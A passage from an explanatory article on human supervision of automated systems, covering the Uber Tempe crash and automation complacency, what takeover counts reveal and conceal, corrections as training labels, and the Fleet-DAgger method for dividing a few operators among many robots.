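| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The fastest average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long. The driver could therefore have prevented the collision only if she had noticed the pedestrian herself.

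The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. The driver might not have needed to stop the car. Volvo, which built it, simulated how its automatic brakes would have responded if Uber had not disabled them during automated driving. They would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because slowing the car would have given the pedestrian time to get out of the way. In the other three, the impact speed would have been below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it shows that a correction can prevent a crash even when the car doesn't have time to stop.

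The safety driver had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. A video service's records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Since her training, she had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails, and cited research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare.

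The NTSB also blamed Uber's management of the risk. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The remaining person had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Regular reviews could have revealed the phone use before the crash.

### What takeover counts reveal and conceal

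About 23 minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same section of road. No crash followed that time, so a log of takeovers would show only uneventful driving. If a hazard had appeared just after she looked down, no one would have been effectively supervising the car. The absence of a takeover therefore can't show whether the machine drove safely, the person was inattentive, or both.

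Takeover counts can also make a system look worse than it is. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers, or 38%, for their analysis of driver behavior. They excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and those whose reason was unclear. Most of the original takeovers were therefore weak evidence of system errors.

The remaining takeovers partly reflect how drivers prefer to brake. Wang and Zhou modeled human braking from what drivers did after taking over, then used the model to predict how they would have approached the vehicle ahead just before the takeover. They compared this prediction with the assisted car's approach, using closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision. For every 0.01 per second by which the assisted car exceeded the prediction, the odds that the system would disengage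 in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. A difference of 0.01 is small, about the same as between times to collision of 5 and 4.8 seconds.

This suggests that people step in when a car brakes later than they would, which may reflect discomfort as well as danger. But the comparison improved predictions of individual takeovers only slightly. The probability that the model ranked a moment just before a disengagement above another moment rose from 75.6% to 76.5%.

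The recordings show the road, the car's movements and the driver's use of the controls, but not where the driver was looking. Volunteers contributed some of the drives, and they may supervise differently from other drivers. The data are good evidence of what happens when people take over, but they don't reliably show how often people should have taken over and didn't.

### Takeovers as training data

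Some learning methods label everything before a takeover as acceptable, except for a short period just before it. Those labels are wrong when the supervisor responds late, even if the supervisor is attentive. The robot arms that made espresso ran at 50 commands a second, so a delay of 2.5 seconds puts 125 commands between the mistake and the correction. The learner may treat the earliest of these commands, including the mistake, as approved. Displays such as PHIL's preview of the robot's path may reduce this error by letting people react to a plan before the robot carries it out.

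*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examines when people intervene, using data from an earlier experiment in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm that put blocks into holes of matching colors. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong color, and participants could grab the arm and guide it at any time. Participants made 3,585 corrections. Many came near the end of the movement, and early ones, at 6.5% of the data, were too rare to analyze separately.

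A misplaced block did no harm, so people might step in sooner if the robot held a knife. Still, the late corrections show that the start of a correction can be a poor indicator of when the robot first went wrong.

Wang and colleagues could predict the timing of corrections better from several features of the robot's movement than from its efficiency alone. They concluded that people respond to the robot's path so far as well as its current position, much as the Q-OIL study found that people step in when progress has stalled. They then tested whether the timing of a correction could help a robot infer which hole the person intended. Using timing along with the position and direction of the person's first push improved the estimate when they excluded corrections from the last tenth of the movement. When they included those corrections, the estimate was better without timing, because the arm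 was usually already near the right hole. Timing also did not improve the estimate once the person had let go, since the arm's final position revealed the goal.

Some corrections are unnecessary, so a takeover isn't proof that the robot made a mistake. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, the same researchers found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. Complacent people would have intervened later, so the effect of competence probably depends on the task. People who guide an arm by hand for an hour are more involved than people who watch a car drive itself.

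As a machine improves, its supervisor makes fewer corrections, and the labels can become less reliable. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 stretches of driving contain an unsafe action, and the supervisor notices 66% of them, the same as the share of time in motion that the Tempe driver wasn't looking down. The learner gets 66 corrections, and the other 34 unsafe actions appear acceptable. If the machine then improves until only 10 stretches contain an unsafe action, but the supervisor notices just half of them, the learner gets five corrections and the other five unsafe actions appear acceptable. The share of unsafe actions with the wrong label rises from about a third to a half.

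The drop from 66 takeovers to five also exaggerates the improvement, because part of the drop comes from lost attention. Someone would have to watch for much longer to replace the missing corrections, as in the labor formula from the Atari experiments. That formula assumes the person notices every catastrophe, so it underestimates the time a less attentive supervisor would need.

### A few people and many robots

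If a robot rarely needs help, having one person watch it all day wastes that person's time. Companies such as Amazon, Waymo and Zoox have remote operators who help a robot when it is at risk or can't make progress. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) study how to divide a few operators among many robots that all learn from the operators' corrections. Hoque had earlier led the work on ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot calls for help when its situation is unfamiliar or risky.

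In Fleet-DAgger, a program gives every robot a priority score at each step and assigns free operators to the robots with the highest scores. An operator either controls the robot remotely or, if it has failed and can't continue, resets it. All the robots use the same policy, so a correction to one can help the others. With M operators and N robots, the researchers measure success by

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

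In the experiments, the reward is the number of completed tasks, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. For example, if 10 operators help 100 robots for 39,900 steps in total and the robots complete 2,000 tasks, the return is (10 / 100) × 2,000 / (1 + 399) = 0.5. A failure lowers the return only through lost tasks and the time a reset takes, so the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless fall from one that injures someone.

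Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors over 10,000 steps in three environments, where the robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs, or turn a cube in a robotic hand. The best method first resets failed robots, then helps those whose policy is uncertain, and then those at risk of failing. At the beginning, however, it leaves failed robots idle so the supervisors can spend their time on corrections. It completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three environments and achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort.

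It also needed fewer resets than the other methods in the two walking tasks, but more in the cube task. The researchers suggest that the cube task was too hard for the robots to do without help, so each reset gave them another chance to drop the cube. For a fleet whose failures are irreversible, the priorities would have to change, because a robot about to cause harm can't wait while an operator resets another.

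The supervisors in the simulation were trained programs that never tired. In a smaller physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes to target positions. The same method did best, but only by a small margin. Several pushes could be equally good, so a robot could be uncertain which one a person would choose even when it didn't need help. Hoque and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Swamy and others that learned from which of four robots a person chose to help, then used what it learned to help the person supervise twelve.

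Fleet-DAgger assumes that operators understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots without delay. In practice, they need time to understand what they see, and the robot may first have to wait for a free operator. Suppose one operator receives an average of one call per minute, at random times, and each call takes exactly 30 seconds. Half of the calls arrive while the operator is busy, and the average wait over all calls is 15 seconds. A warehouse arm can stop and wait that long. A car at 30 meters per second would travel 450 meters in that time, so a remote operator can help it only if it can first stop safely by itself.
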